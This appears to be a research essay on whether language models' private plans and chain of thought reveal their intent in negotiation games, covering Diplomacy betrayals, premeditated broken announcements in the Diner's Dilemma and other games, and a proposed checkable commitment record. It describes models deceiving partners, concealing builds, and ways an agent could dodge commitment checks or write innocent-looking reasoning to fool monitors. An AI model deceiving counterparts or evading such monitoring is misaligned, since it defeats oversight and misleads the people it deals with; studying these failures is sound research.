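In one game, Kimi-K2 as France demanded that Italy pull back its armies, and Italy complied. Kimi-K2 invaded anyway, writing in its diary that moving the army from Tuscany to Rome "disrupts Italy's southern holdings and prepares for further expansion". Every's *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* shows Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 plotting in their diaries to betray each other. These entries give motives in plain English but don't establish that the motives caused the moves. Nobody has yet reported how often the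 models' orders differed from the intents in their diaries.

### Plan, announcement and action

The best evidence on how often language models' public statements differ from their private plans comes from simpler games. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models play six games for ten rounds. In each round, every model privately wrote down its planned action and announcement, then made a public announcement, then acted. One of the games was the Diner's Dilemma, in which friends split a restaurant bill equally and each is tempted to order the expensive meal.

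| Private plan | Announcement | Order | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | Honest |
| Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | Planned to deceive, then kept its word |
| Cheap | Cheap | Expensive | Impulsive deviation |
| Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | Premeditated deception |

How often models broke their announcements depended more on the game than on the model. In groups of identical models, GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 96.7% of the time in the Diner's Dilemma and 15.3% in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% in Weakest Link to 61.9% in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player has to make a sacrifice or all of them lose. Where models broke their announcements most often, they had written the deviation into their private plans in over 90% of cases. The exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma,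 where it had planned only 4.5% of its deviations in advance.

Shi and colleagues define this premeditation rate as

|{aᵃᶜᵗ ≠ aᵖᵘᵇ and aᵖᵘᵇ ≠ aᵖˡᵃⁿ}| / |{aᵃᶜᵗ ≠ aᵖᵘᵇ}|,

where the three actions are those the model took, announced and planned. They say they don't count cases where the action matches neither the plan nor the announcement, but the formula does count them. A model that planned to catch five fish, announced one and caught three would qualify. The highest rates aren't affected, because they come from games with only two possible actions.

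Some broken announcements hurt no one. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick usually announced the expensive meal but ordered the cheap one, and players in its group earned 2.99 each, compared with 2.00 in GPT-5.2's group, which ordered the expensive meal every round.

In this experiment the private text usually predicted the action, more reliably than a sceptic about written reasoning might have expected. The researchers caution that the model also generated the plan, so they can report only stated premeditation. Asking for the intended action and the announcement separately may also have suggested to the models that the two could differ.

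Other studies ignore private text. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares what agents in a sustainability game declare with what they then do. *Age of LLM* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison in a two-player war game and finds that models announced only 14% of the silos they built, compared with 41% of the tanks. The gap suggests concealment, but the models may also have forgotten to mention the silos or had more urgent things to write about. A private plan with an entry such as "don't mention the silo" would be strong evidence of concealment, although the absence of such an entry would prove little.

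### How the two approaches compare

| | Cicero's intent | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Causal role | A direct input to the message, from the planner that also sets the orders | Can affect both message and action, to a degree that varies by task |
| Coverage | Two players' orders up to the next movement turn | Potentially anything, with unknown gaps |
| Checkability | A program can compare it exactly with the orders | Someone has to interpret the text before comparing it with anything |
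| Cost | A formal language, labelled messages and a planner for each task | Extra text for each answer, a monitor, and limits on how developers train the model |

A chain of thought contains more than Cicero's intents do, but a reader of the intents knows exactly what is missing from them. A chain of thought may leave out the part that decided the action and still read as if it were complete.

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought affects a model's answer much as they could test an intent, by changing it and seeing what else changes. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short and inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks. A developer would therefore have to repeat the test for each kind of task.

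Reasoning text is much easier to get than Cicero's intents, which largely explains why it has spread and Cicero's design hasn't. But to keep it informative, developers might have to turn down a more efficient architecture or avoid training the reasoning to be shorter or more polite. That training could teach a model to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does.

### Adding a formal commitment

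A developer could keep the free reasoning and add a short record that a program can check. Before each message, a model playing England would write a record such as COMMIT(France, NTH S BEL - HOL, this turn), or NONE if the message contains no promise. When the model submitted its orders, the program would check that they included NTH S BEL - HOL. If the order was missing, the model would have to restore it or tell France before the turn ended, which Cicero never had to do. The intent field in the *Democratizing Diplomacy* diary, which is now unchecked free text, could hold the record.

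A formal record would also help when different models deal with each other. Shi and colleagues found that some models treated announcements as binding and others as non-binding, and that the resulting gaps in payoff lasted all ten rounds. A shared field with a fixed meaning would remove that misunderstanding if every model's developer enforced the meaning.

Faithful CoT, a method by Lyu and colleagues that Young describes, already makes part of a model's reasoning binding. It translates a question into a program and runs the program to get the answer, so the answer necessarily depends on the program. This works for structured problems but not for open-ended reasoning, which is why a commitment record would cover only the promise and leave the rest in English.

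An agent could easily get around such a record by writing NONE and making the promise in English anyway. Catching this requires a program that can read promises, and the existing ones make many mistakes. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses a reward model from Cicero to detect Diplomacy proposals that are likely to be deceptive, which gives the player receiving them some help. A simpler remedy is to show the record to France, who could then treat any promise outside it as worthless. That would make negotiation stiffer, and people might resent dealing with a partner who will only stand by what is in the record.

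If developers reward a model during training for keeping its recorded commitments, it may learn to make fewer of them, or only ones that are easy to keep, like the promises of neutrality that the Diplomacy models mostly kept. If they also penalise suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to produce innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour. It would be safer to enforce the recorded commitments and leave the chain of thought out of the reward, though Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding the final output can shape the reasoning indirectly, because the same network produces both.

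The record would not help with omissions either. England could keep every commitment to France and never mention that it is sending a fleet to Brest. The chain of thought might reveal that plan, but a monitor would have to find it without a formal entry to compare it with.
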